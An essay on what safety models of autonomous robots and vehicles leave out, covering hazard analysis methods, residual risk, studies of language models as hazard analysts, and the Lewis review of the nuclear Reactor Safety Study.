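# What a safety model of an autonomous system may leave out, and what its incompleteness does to claims of acceptable risk

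## System models, hazards and residual risk

Safety engineers base their analysis on a system model, which is a description of a machine, its surroundings and its possible failures. For an autonomous car, drone or robot, the model covers how the machine senses, decides and moves, and the roads, weather and people around it. It also lists hazards and describes how causes lead to harm. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A delivery robot standing in a traffic lane is a hazard even at four in the morning, when it will probably hurt nobody.

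Engineers usually record hazards in a hazard log. In the template that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes, the analysis behind the log covers accidents, hazards, causes, the size of the risk and possible mitigations. The list of causes can be long, since one accident can happen in many ways. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that hits a tree. Its sensors may have missed the tree, or its software may have failed to classify it as a tree, had no information that trees are impassable, planned a bad path around it, or chosen to hit it to avoid something worse. Each of these causes needs a different repair, though the last may need none.

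Tate argues that developers need a model because ordinary testing cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system will have to make a decision. A model lets them reason from the tested cases to the untested ones, which gives them some ground for expecting good behaviour there. Regulators have come to expect such reasoning too. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted an international regulation for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Under a related UN draft, which the law firm Sidley summarised in March in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer uses the safety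 case to show that it has identified and mitigated the hazards and validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope. The manufacturer cannot show this without a list of hazards, which is already part of a model.

Two more terms belong to the part of the model that describes the world. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the makers intend the system to operate. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) explains how to specify one. A scenario is a described course of events, with its road, weather and other actors. The vocabulary standard ISO 34501 (ISO, 2022) builds a scenario out of scenes, each a snapshot of all the "entities" present, and defines an entity as an element of interest. A tree is normally scenery, for example, but becomes a moving entity if the test concerns a tree that falls. The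 model therefore starts to leave things out when somebody decides what is of interest, before there is any scenario to analyse.

### A robot crosses a street

The figures in the following example are invented, but the speed is close to the 5 miles per hour (2.2 metres per second) that FOX 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia* gives for one real fleet.

A delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second and has to cross a road 7 metres wide. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs $2^2/(2 \times 2) = 1$ metre to stop. Its program therefore selects whether to go or stop when the robot is 1 metre from the kerb. If it goes, it has to cover that metre, the 7 metres of road and its own length of 1 metre. That is 9 metres, which takes 4.5 seconds. Cars drive at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and cover 63 metres in that time. The engineers'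 rule is that the robot goes only if the nearest car is at least 70 metres away, and otherwise stops.

The model has three variables (the robot's position, the robot's speed and the distance of the nearest car), and its state space is the set of all combinations of their values. The hazard list has one entry: the robot is in the road when a car reaches it. The robot is safe in this model because only two cases are possible. If the car is 70 metres away or more, it is still at least 7 metres away when the robot has cleared the road. If the car is nearer, the robot stops at the kerb.

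### Verification and validation

The engineers have just done verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that a system which meets its specification is safe and fit for use in the real world. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two in a way that suits the robot well: verification evaluates correctness under specified conditions, and validation compares those conditions with the ones that hold in experiment. A property proved on the model carries over to the machine only if the two sets of conditions agree closely enough.

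Suppose a car approaches at 20 metres per second instead of 14. It covers 90 metres while the robot crosses. If it starts 70 metres away, it arrives after 3.5 seconds, when the robot is 6 metres into a 7-metre road. The proof is valid and the software meets its specification, but the proof assumes that nobody speeds.

Further proofs would not have revealed this. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that only measurements can show whether a model faithfully represents the machine's control choices, its actuators and its environment. That paper and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describe ModelPlex, a method that derives run-time checks from a verified model. A computer on the machine can use these checks to compare its measurements with what the model allows. Such a check could detect the speeding car, but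 it ensures only the safety property that somebody specified, which here covers one hazard.

Validation is also limited in scope. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) treats a model as valid for a particular domain and purpose, and calls for a new validation effort when either changes. Checking the robot's model on dry 7-metre streets therefore does not validate it for a four-lane road. The paper also cites a test from the simulation literature, under which a model is valid if it leads to decisions similar to those one would make by experimenting on the system itself. A model can pass this test and still leave out a great deal. For example, the robot's model omits the colour of cars, which is acceptable if the distance sensor works equally well on every colour.

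### Four kinds of omission

On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot built by Starship Technologies entered a junction in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine were injured, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). The bus also hit the robot, but the braking caused the falls. The toy model omits this hazard. In it, two seconds after the robot sets off, the robot is 3 metres into the road and a bus that started 70 metres away is 42 metres away. The driver cannot know that the robot will clear the road with half a second to spare. If he brakes hard and stops in time, the model's claim that no vehicle hits the robot is still true, but people are hurt anyway. The hazard list needed a second entry for the robot being in the road close enough to a vehicle to make its driver brake hard.

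It needed others too. In March 2026 robots from two different companies shattered two glass bus shelters in Chicago within a week, with no car involved. One of the operators, Coco Robotics, told reporters that it had never hit a structure of that kind in more than a million miles of deliveries, as The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* relates. (The companies may well have had "robot hits a fixed object" in their own hazard logs. The toy model does not.)

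A missing factor is something that varies, might affect safety and appears nowhere in the model. Road friction is one, because the model treats braking as a constant and omits the friction it depends on. On ice the robot might decelerate at only 0.5 metres per second squared. It then needs 4 metres to stop, so if it brakes 1 metre before the kerb, it slides 3 metres into the road, even though its decision not to cross was correct. Real machines have many such factors, some of them obscure. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) mentions the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera, and vibration that reaches a sensor because of where it is mounted.

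ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, when a function works as built but is not good enough for the situation. In this standard, a triggering condition is the circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. An icy kerb is one example, since the brakes themselves are working. The older ISO 26262 series covers faults in the electronics and assumes that the intended function is safe.

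An analysis can include every relevant variable and still omit some combinations of their values. The toy robot's model includes position and speed, but the engineers analysed only crossings at 2 metres per second. They left out the region of the state space where the robot is stopped in the middle of the road. A stopped robot never clears the road, so no gap in the traffic is large enough for it. ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란* reports that a Coco robot stopped on railway tracks in Miami in January 2026 and was destroyed by a train. The analysis also omits the neighbouring region, where the robot moves slowly. The robot in the FOX 29 report kept rolling with a damaged wheel after a truck hit it. At half its normal speed, the toy robot would take 9 seconds to cross, during which a car would travel 126 metres.

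The fourth kind is a missing interaction, where the parts are harmless separately and dangerous together. Starship's account of the Tallinn crash illustrates this, if it is right. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports the explanation given by Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo. He said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood, and that the absence of approaching vehicles may have contributed to its crossing. He also said that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. This is a manufacturer's early explanation of its own accident, so it deserves some caution. Even leaving the sensor aside, a team that tested the darkness, the billboard, the aligned signals and the empty road one at a time would run four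 tests and miss eleven combinations of two or more. Aaviksoo told the press that the robots had already passed that junction more than 4,000 times without trouble, which is what one would expect if the conditions rarely coincide.

Interactions can also involve people. Cars in the toy model keep to 14 metres per second whatever the robot does, but real drivers react to it. Suppose a polite driver stops 30 metres away to let the robot cross. The robot's rule requires 70 metres, so both wait. Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?*, a report on an earlier Tallinn collision in which a waiting robot set off into the side of a turning bus, advises drivers not to yield for a similar reason, which is that the robot takes a long time to treat their car as a stationary object. If engineers fixed the standoff by making the robot ignore stationary cars, the driver could lose patience and pull away just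 as the robot set off, even though both were following sensible rules.

The boundaries between the four kinds are not sharp. The stalled robot, for instance, could be classed as a missing factor (motor failure). The distinction is useful mainly because each kind requires a different search. Adding variables to the list, for example, will not reveal an unexamined combination of those already on it.

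### Omissions on purpose and omissions by oversight

Engineers leave some factors out of a safety model deliberately. For example, an engineer may leave falling trees out of a robot's model because they are rare, and write that reason down so that a reviewer can object to it. A safe-to-eliminate factor is one that somebody has left out with an argument, which may be wrong, that its omission cannot make the risk unacceptable. Factors are also left out because nobody thought of them. If nobody on the team ever thought about standing bus passengers, there is no recorded reason for a reviewer to object to.

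Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the likelihoods of many chains of failures. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in the model, uncertainty about the model's form, and "completeness uncertainty", which concerns what the model leaves out. The foreword counts screening and simplification as forms of completeness uncertainty, so even a well-documented omission contributes to it.

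An earlier draft, the NRC's *NUREG-1855*, also mentions factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for handling. For example, the robot's engineers may know that children like to jump in front of it, but have no idea how to model the children. They then leave the children out deliberately, but their reason for doing so has no bearing on whether the omission is safe.

An analyst may also think of something without recording it. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017) distinguishes causal paths that analysts consider openly, those they consider only implicitly, and those unknown at the start. For example, an experienced engineer may have allowed for darkness when she chose the 70 metres but never said so. Her successor, who sees a generous margin and a complaint about slow deliveries, might cut it to 64 without knowing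 that the margin allowed for darkness.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* treats a hazard analysis as complete and valid if suitably qualified people followed appropriate methods. A team may be unable to offer more than this, since there are strong arguments that completeness cannot be shown, but evidence about how the team searched does not establish how many hazards it missed. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, warns that if a team has found no negative evidence at all, "we probably haven't looked hard enough".

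### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures have been taken, from known and unknown causes together. It has three parts:

$$R = R_m + R_d + R_u$$

Here $R_m$ is the modelled remainder, the risk that remains in the model once the safety measures are in place. $R_d$ is the risk from deliberate omissions, and $R_u$ is the risk from everything nobody thought of. An accident that needs both a modelled cause and an omitted one counts towards $R_d$ or $R_u$, since the model would not have predicted it.

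Suppose the robot's operator wants no more than 5 injuries per ten million crossings. The model gives 1, and the engineers argue that their deliberate omissions add at most 1 more. That leaves room for 3, so the claim is true only if $R_u$ is at most 3, and nothing in the model shows whether it is. A better model of the brakes might usefully lower $R_m$ from 1 to 0.5, but it would do little to show whether the claim is true.

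(Omissions can also make a model too gloomy. Real drivers brake for robots, so a model without braking drivers will predict too many collisions, even as it misses the passengers who fall. The correction for an omission can be negative.)

ISO 21448 similarly separates known from unknown, with one clause on evaluating the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios and another on the risk from unknown ones. The second is easy to overlook. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls for methods to determine the residual risk of a vehicle within a given ODD and tested with a given set of scenarios. Read narrowly, this covers only $R_m$, though the paper also stresses that vehicles in city traffic will meet unknown scenarios. It also notes that the driver of an ordinary car is responsible for handling whatever the designers did not foresee. $R_u$ has become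 so pressing because the robot has no driver on board to do this.

Whether a given $R$ is acceptable is a separate matter, which *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) ties, following the ISO standards, to valid societal or moral concepts. But one has to arrive at an $R$ first. Since nobody proposes to model everything, the dispute among practitioners is over what makes an omission safe. They give six answers:

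1. The omitted item adds too little to the risk to matter, by a threshold stated in advance.
2. A proof shows that the safety claim holds whatever the omitted factor does.
3. The system will not operate in the conditions concerned (on icy days the robots stay indoors).
4. Tests show that varying the factor hardly changes the outcome.
5. The developers have estimated the risk from what they have not seen, and it is small enough.
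6. No omission is safe for good, so developers should treat each one as an assumption and monitor it in service.

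## Why no model of an autonomous system can be shown to be complete

Engineers would not need any of these six answers if they could show that their model was complete, meaning that it contained every hazard, factor and region of the state space that matters to the safety claim. There are five arguments, of varying strength, that they cannot show this. Some apply to any machine, others mainly to autonomous ones.

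### A list with no stopping rule

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers meet weekly to look for hazards. They add six to their list in the first week, two in the second and none in the third. They may well stop there, but the third meeting shows only that these people, using these methods, thought of nothing new that day. Although one missing hazard is enough to prove that the list is incomplete, no number of meetings that find nothing can prove that it is complete.

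A search has a stopping rule if somebody fixes a finite set of candidates in advance. If a robot has 12 components, engineers can test all 66 pairs for interference and then stop. But nobody has a finite set of candidate hazards for a street. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) mentions a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, in nine categories, but nothing in the catalogue rules out further types.

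This argument is decisive, and it applies to simple appliances as much as to robots. Its use is limited, though, because it doesn't show how much is missing. A list of hazards is incomplete whether it lacks one trivial hazard or fifty lethal ones.

### Proofs and their premises

Even a proof that covers infinitely many cases at once doesn't remove the need to search, because it rests on premises. The proof about the toy robot covers every possible distance of the nearest car, but it assumes that cars drive at 14 metres per second, which nobody has proved. The engineers could derive that premise from another one (say, that the city has installed speed bumps that no car can cross any faster), but the chain has to end in something that somebody measured or assumed.

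Verification has to assume more when a system includes learned software. Sifakis and Harel hold that engineers cannot formally verify such software, and suggest "relative verification", in which engineers verify the other components on the assumption that the learned ones are correct. They consider this the best verification available for systems that combine the two. For the robot, the engineers would be assuming that the camera software correctly reports the distance of the nearest car, and much of the danger comes from the possibility that it doesn't.

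They are also pessimistic about proofs that cover many machines together. Methods that work for a fixed set of components run into undecidability (no algorithm can settle every case) when the number of components is not fixed, as in traffic. Machines that are each safe separately may also behave badly as a group. In their example, four vehicles reach a four-way stop together, all obey the right-of-way rule, and wait for each other indefinitely.

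No proof about a machine can establish its own premises. Proofs are still worth writing, because engineers have to state their premises to write one. They can then measure some of those premises before release and check others while the machine runs.

### Open environments and learned components

A robot on a public street will meet situations that its designers did not foresee. *What's Really Different with AI?* treats this as a root cause of the difficulty in assuring automated vehicles, and concludes that developers can reduce the resulting risk but never eliminate it. The paper's worked example is an automated car that passes a row of parked cars while a pedestrian, hidden between two of them, is about to step out. The car's ODD includes both pedestrians and parked vehicles, but its specification omits hidden areas that might contain a pedestrian. This is a good example of a missing interaction.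 It is a less good example of the unforeseeable, since most human drivers know to watch for it. (A convincing example of something that nobody can foresee is hard to produce in advance.)

The argument rests on experience rather than logic, so its strength depends on where the system operates. It is weak for a robot in a locked warehouse with marked lanes and very strong for one on a city pavement. Road vehicles that stay within a mapped and fenced-off area are somewhere in between. Sifakis and Harel expect such areas to be far more predictable and to have vastly fewer possible interactions.

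Learned components cause a different problem. An engineer who writes an obstacle detector by hand decides what it depends on, but a neural network may come to depend on anything that distinguishes training images with obstacles from those without. If the robot's makers photographed cars mostly in dry, sunny weather, the detector may rely partly on the shadow under a car, which is faint in the rain. The safety model would leave out shadows because nobody would have thought to list them as a factor.

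Such dependencies are hard to find. *What's Really Different with AI?* explains that a network can have trillions of interacting parameters, which nobody can follow without indirect methods, and that a small change in input can change the output a great deal. This makes it harder to justify leaving out details that seem irrelevant, such as the colour of cars in the toy model. An engineer can confirm from the physics that colour doesn't affect an ultrasonic sensor, but with a learned camera system she would have to think of colour and then test whether it matters. The argument is strong at present, though better tools for explaining networks could weaken it.

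Open streets and learned software pose separate problems. A robot with entirely hand-written software would still meet unforeseen situations on the street, and a learned detector in a sealed factory would still respond to features that nobody listed. *What's Really Different with AI?* likewise treats the need to define inputs carefully as a problem for any system in an open environment. The problems it treats as specific to AI concern the learned component itself and include opacity, sensitivity to small changes in input, inadequate training data and performance shortfalls.

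### Changes after the analysis

Even a complete model would become incomplete as the system and its surroundings changed. Cities move crossings, children learn that the robot stops when they throw something in front of it, and the company updates the software. Sifakis and Harel observe that makers of autonomous vehicles modify critical software over the air, contrary to standard engineering practice. The surroundings of older machines change too, but a lift, for example, has a simple task and a fixed way of doing it, so fewer of the changes matter.

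This argument alone does not rule out engineers showing that a model was complete on the day they finished it, so it is the weakest of the five arguments for impossibility. It matters in practice because a fleet may stay in service for years based on one analysis.

Neither paper offers any hope of a complete list of what could go wrong, and they disagree mostly about how to respond. Sifakis and Harel think that traditional risk analysis, which presupposes an exhaustive search for causes at the design stage, does not scale to autonomous systems, and that developers will have to rely more on protection at run time. *What's Really Different with AI?* defends traditional engineering rigour as necessary for safety, and recommends analysing the surroundings more carefully before anyone designs the machine.

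### FMEA and STPA

Most of the evidence on how incomplete real hazard lists are comes from studies in which people analysed the same system by different methods, usually including FMEA and STPA.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide the machine into parts, write down how each part could fail, and trace the effect of each failure on the whole. They usually also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to set priorities. In an FMEA of the delivery robot, one row might read "wheel motor jams; robot stops in the road". The method covers every part, but it has no natural row for an incident in which every part works as designed, such as when the robot judges the gap correctly, sets off and frightens a bus driver.

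STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, works downwards from losses. Nancy Leveson has developed it since 2004 on the view that many accidents come from unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what sends commands to what, and with what feedback. For every command they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

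- Nobody gives the command when it is necessary.
- Somebody gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The robot's "go" command with a bus 70 metres away would fall under the second of these, but only if somebody had listed injured bus passengers among the losses. Otherwise the analysts would have no reason to call the command unsafe.

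### Different analysts find different hazards

Even official safety analyses have turned out to lack items when repeated with another method. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reviews several cases. In one, a team applied STPA to a procedure for changing altitude in oceanic airspace and identified 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents. In another, a team applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft that supplies the International Space Station. They found all the causes of loss listed in the analysis used to certify it, plus others in the software and the system design. The review notes that people involved in developing STPA made the earlier comparisons of this kind, so one should be careful about concluding that STPA is the better method, but the official analyses still lacked the items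 these teams found.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. One of the three methods was fault tree analysis, in which analysts work backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The groups had two hours per task, after two hours of training. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that the groups wrote down and sorted them into types, such as a missing input or a wrong output.

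| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of all types reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The shares of requirements add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if no two methods ever produced the same requirement. It seems more likely that the researchers added the three lists together without removing duplicates, in which case the shares do not show that each method missed more than half of the requirements. The types are better evidence, since their shares add up to 160% and so must overlap. Even the best method missed 30% of the types that the three methods found between them, and the experiment could not detect anything that all three missed. The ranking of the methods is uncertain, because the students had little experience of safety analysis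 and each average comes from only three group reports.

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One author had already carried out the STPA, and another carried out the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. The STPA identified 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Together they identified 30 different hazards, so each analyst missed at least a quarter of the total. FMEA did about as well as STPA on software hazards, despite its reputation for being poor at them. Because only one analyst used each method, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the lists comes from the methods and how much from the people.

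The authors classed no hazard in either list as human error. They suggest that the system involves little human input, which may be right. But they also say that a driver who intervenes during automatic braking deactivates the system. Neither list includes a driver who intervenes and then eases off the pedal too early, which seems worth an entry.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models could serve as cheap additional analysts, and researchers tested several uses of them in 2025 and 2026. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported high accuracy on STPA tasks, measured against analyses that engineers and researchers had built. This result is encouraging for saving time but is weak evidence about completeness, because a test scored against human analyses gives no credit for finding a hazard that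 the humans missed.

The same limit applies to a much larger test. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,000 cases from industrial projects. Every case concerned the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not. The models received a description of the situation, wrote down what could happen and who was at risk, and then rated the risk. With a few worked examples in the prompt, all nine named the people at risk almost as fully as the experts had, scoring above 0.95 out of 1. But the best score for the chain of events leading to the hazard was only 0.20. The paper concludes that models are good at describing hazards and bad at rating risk, but the first claim seems generous given that score.

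Incorrect ratings can also cause omissions. The lowest rating in this scheme means that ordinary quality management is enough, so the standard sets no further safety requirements for a hazard with that rating. The models wrongly gave this rating to 14.9% of the more serious cases, and to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces an STPA with "completeness by construction". For every command in the control structure, the software creates four slots, one for each way in which the command could be unsafe. A language model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This defines when the analysis is finished, and it should prevent a tired analyst from skipping rows. However, the language model also writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure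 without any such constraint. If it omits the bus driver from the control structure, the software will not create slots for the driver's commands.

The quality of the analyst still matters. Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on its own design and checked the output against 29 safety principles for tools of this kind. A strong pair of language models recovered 26 principles, and a weaker pair using the same procedure recovered 15.

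*HaGen*, the tool in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), has a similar restriction. It generates hazard scenarios based on incident reports to NASA, but the user chooses the bad outcome from set categories, and the basic version uses a predefined list of permitted values. It may well generate a new route to a familiar outcome, but it is not designed to generate outcomes outside those categories.

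Engineers who start from a machine's draft may also look only at the areas it covers. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) raises this concern and derives mathematical limits on performance for four ways of dividing the work between people and AI. The paper is theoretical, so it does not establish how often engineers are misled in practice. But if the concern is right, having an engineer review a language model's list is a poor substitute for having a second team write its own list from scratch.

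### Estimating how many hazards are missing

A second team is useful for more than the hazards it adds. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many in the next catch have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, works on hazard lists. Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Team A found 20 of team B's 30, or two-thirds. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, then team A found about two-thirds of those too, so the total is about

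$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of shared hazards. The teams have found $40 + 30 - 20 = 50$ different hazards between them, so about 10 are missing. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the estimate by 5 in either direction.

The larger problem is the assumption that team B's list is a fair sample. Suppose there are another 30 hazards that neither team could have found, because both consist of roboticists who have never thought about standing bus passengers. These hazards don't change any of the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is 90, and 40 hazards are missing instead of 10.

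The estimate can be far too low even if each team has some chance of finding every hazard. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which 40 are obvious and 60 obscure, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. Each team then finds about $36 + 6 = 42$. They have about $40 \times 0.9^2 + 60 \times 0.1^2 = 33$ in common, so the estimated total is $42 \times 42 / 33 \approx 53$. The teams have found 51 different hazards between them and would conclude that two or three are missing, when 49 are. In general, the estimate is too low whenever both teams find the same hazards easy to identify, as one would expect of engineers with the same training and the same documents.

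The estimate can also be too high. If the teams describe the same hazard in different words and a reviewer overlooks 5 of the 20 matches, the estimate rises from 60 to 80. Such matches are easy to miss. An early version of the tool by Tetteh and colleagues reported total disagreement between analyses that merely used different names for the same controllers. A later version, which compared words, still produced match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a comparison by meaning.

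For example, Sulaman and colleagues list 21 hazards from FMEA and 22 from STPA, and count 13 as shared. This gives an estimated total of $21 \times 22 / 13 \approx 36$, about 6 more than the 30 they found. Two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA hazards. If each of these pairs counts as one hazard, the FMEA list has 19 entries and the lists share 11, so the estimate becomes $19 \times 22 / 11 = 38$. The true number may be higher, since both analysts may have overlooked drivers' mistakes. It may also be lower, because FMEA and STPA lead people to look in different places, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

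Capture-recapture is probably most useful as a warning. If two teams find few of the same hazards and their lists are matched correctly, both teams have likely missed many more. If they find nearly all the same hazards, this may only mean that they think alike. In both cases, the method estimates only the number of hazards, and one missing hazard can be more dangerous than ten others. Estimating the risk from missing hazards requires the statistics of rare events.

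### Completeness for a stated purpose

Defenders of modelling can accept all of this and still argue that a safety model needs to include only the things that could make its particular claim false. Sifakis and Harel give an example from simulation. Engineers can state basic traffic rules, and check whether a vehicle follows them, without modelling the weather. They add that the weather can still affect how the vehicle moves, and therefore the results of the simulation. A model of the vehicle may therefore need to include the weather even though a model of the rules can omit it.

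The reply works for narrow claims. One such claim is that the robot's software never selects "go" while the distance sensor reports a car within 70 metres. This depends only on the software, and engineers can examine all of it. For a program this small, they could show that their model was complete for this claim, assuming the computer executes the program correctly.

Showing that a model is complete gets harder as the claim gets closer to what people care about. If the claim is that the robot never sets off while a car is actually within 70 metres, the model must also include everything that can make the sensor give a wrong reading. If the claim is that no vehicle ever hits the robot, the model must also include speeding drivers and icy kerbs. If the claim is that the robot causes no more than a certain number of injuries, the model must also include the bus passengers and whatever else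 nobody has thought of. A stated purpose limits what the model must contain only if it rules things out, and the purpose of showing that a system is "acceptably safe" rules out very little.

The same difficulty affects methods that group similar situations. Sifakis and Harel describe a technique in which testers define classes of equivalent scenarios and test one from each, which can greatly reduce the number of tests. Each result covers the whole class if its scenarios really are equivalent. But someone has to judge that, for example, a wet road and a dry road belong in the same class, and that judgment is a premise about the world like any other.

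Defenders of a broad claim cannot show that their model is complete, so they have to settle for a good reason to believe that whatever is missing contributes little to the risk. The Lewis report took this position on nuclear reactors in 1978.

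## Leaving out what adds little to the risk

The Lewis report reviewed the first full estimate of the risk from nuclear power plants, the US NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400. The study took three years and about 70 person-years of work. Its team drew event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They used fault trees to estimate how often each system would fail. Each path through an event tree is an accident sequence, and a reactor has far more sequences than anyone can calculate, so the team kept a fairly small number they thought mattered and dropped the rest.

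Screening removes a hazard or event from further analysis because it meets a stated criterion of low likelihood or low consequence. Its defenders argue that analysts have limited time, which is better spent on a sequence that contributes a tenth of the risk than on one that contributes a millionth. A shorter model is also easier for outsiders to check. Defenders claim that including the dropped items would barely change the total risk, not that those items are harmless.

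The WASH-1400 team's results suggest that the effort they saved was worth saving. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, reports that the team found small coolant leaks mattered much more than people had thought, and the very large leaks that designers had treated as the ultimate accident mattered less.

### The Lewis review

In 1977 a congressman complained that WASH-1400 gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted that event trees and fault trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead for "reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted", and counted a contribution as significant if it changed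 the overall risk by a factor of two or more. This test is fairly generous, because a model can leave out nearly half of the true risk without omitting anything significant by that definition.

A model can leave out too much risk because its team never thought of an accident sequence or dropped one too early. The WASH-1400 team claimed that the sequences they had dropped added little risk even when taken together. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study, had no reason to doubt this but had not checked it. To judge the sequences nobody had thought of, they looked at the operating record. Reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that early signs of a major missed route to a core melt might have begun to appear. The reviewers knew of none, with the possible exception of one fire. Some of them concluded that unidentified sequences could multiply the risk by a small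 number at most. Frank von Hippel, another reviewer, doubted that anyone could be so confident about the sum of so many known and unknown sequences.

The argument from early signs works best for accidents that need several small failures, each of which occasionally happens by itself. It works badly for a large earthquake, which can break many things at once even if none of them has broken before. WASH-1400 concluded that earthquakes, fires and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk, but its reviewers were unconvinced.

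The fire that made them hesitate happened on 22 March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared. It began with human error and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because cables ran closer together than the rules allowed. After five and a half hours the operators lost the last four of the reactor's eleven relief valves, and the only pump still supplying water was not intended for that purpose. They repaired the valves in time. WASH-1400 does not include fire among the important causes of accidents, though an appendix analyses the Browns Ferry fire.

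That analysis shows how a probability can be wrong even after somebody has thought of the event. To estimate the chance that the last four valves might have failed earlier, when the reactor was hotter, the team treated the failure as random, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours, which gives a chance of $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they failed because the air ran out. Lewis and colleagues point out that, by the same formula, a car that has just driven 250 miles on a full tank of petrol would have about a one-in-seven chance of driving 500 on the next.

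### The industry's reply and the later record

EPRI, the power companies' research institute, had reviewed WASH-1400 itself, and a contractor, Science Applications, Inc., compared EPRI's reviews with the Lewis report. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports that they generally agreed, but not on whether WASH-1400's estimates were too low. It calculates that the estimates were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. By the same calculation, WASH-1400's error bars were 13 times too small, which supports the reviewers' complaint that it understated its uncertainty.

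The reply is a weaker defence of the omissions than it looks. The error could be a factor of nearly 4, well above the factor of 2 that Lewis and colleagues counted as significant. The reply also concerns only the total risk. If the team overestimated the risk from pipes and pumps, that could offset the missing fires in the total, but a plant owner who relied on the model would still spend too much on pumps and too little on fire doors.

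In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of WASH-1400's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors. The NRC's history *The Reactor Safety Study* notes that the WASH-1400 team had included both in its analysis and named them as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis committee, went further in a 2015 lecture quoted by Bartel, saying that after 40 years there were no important accident sequences that the study had missed. This is strong testimony from a former reviewer, though it depends heavily on which sequences count as important.

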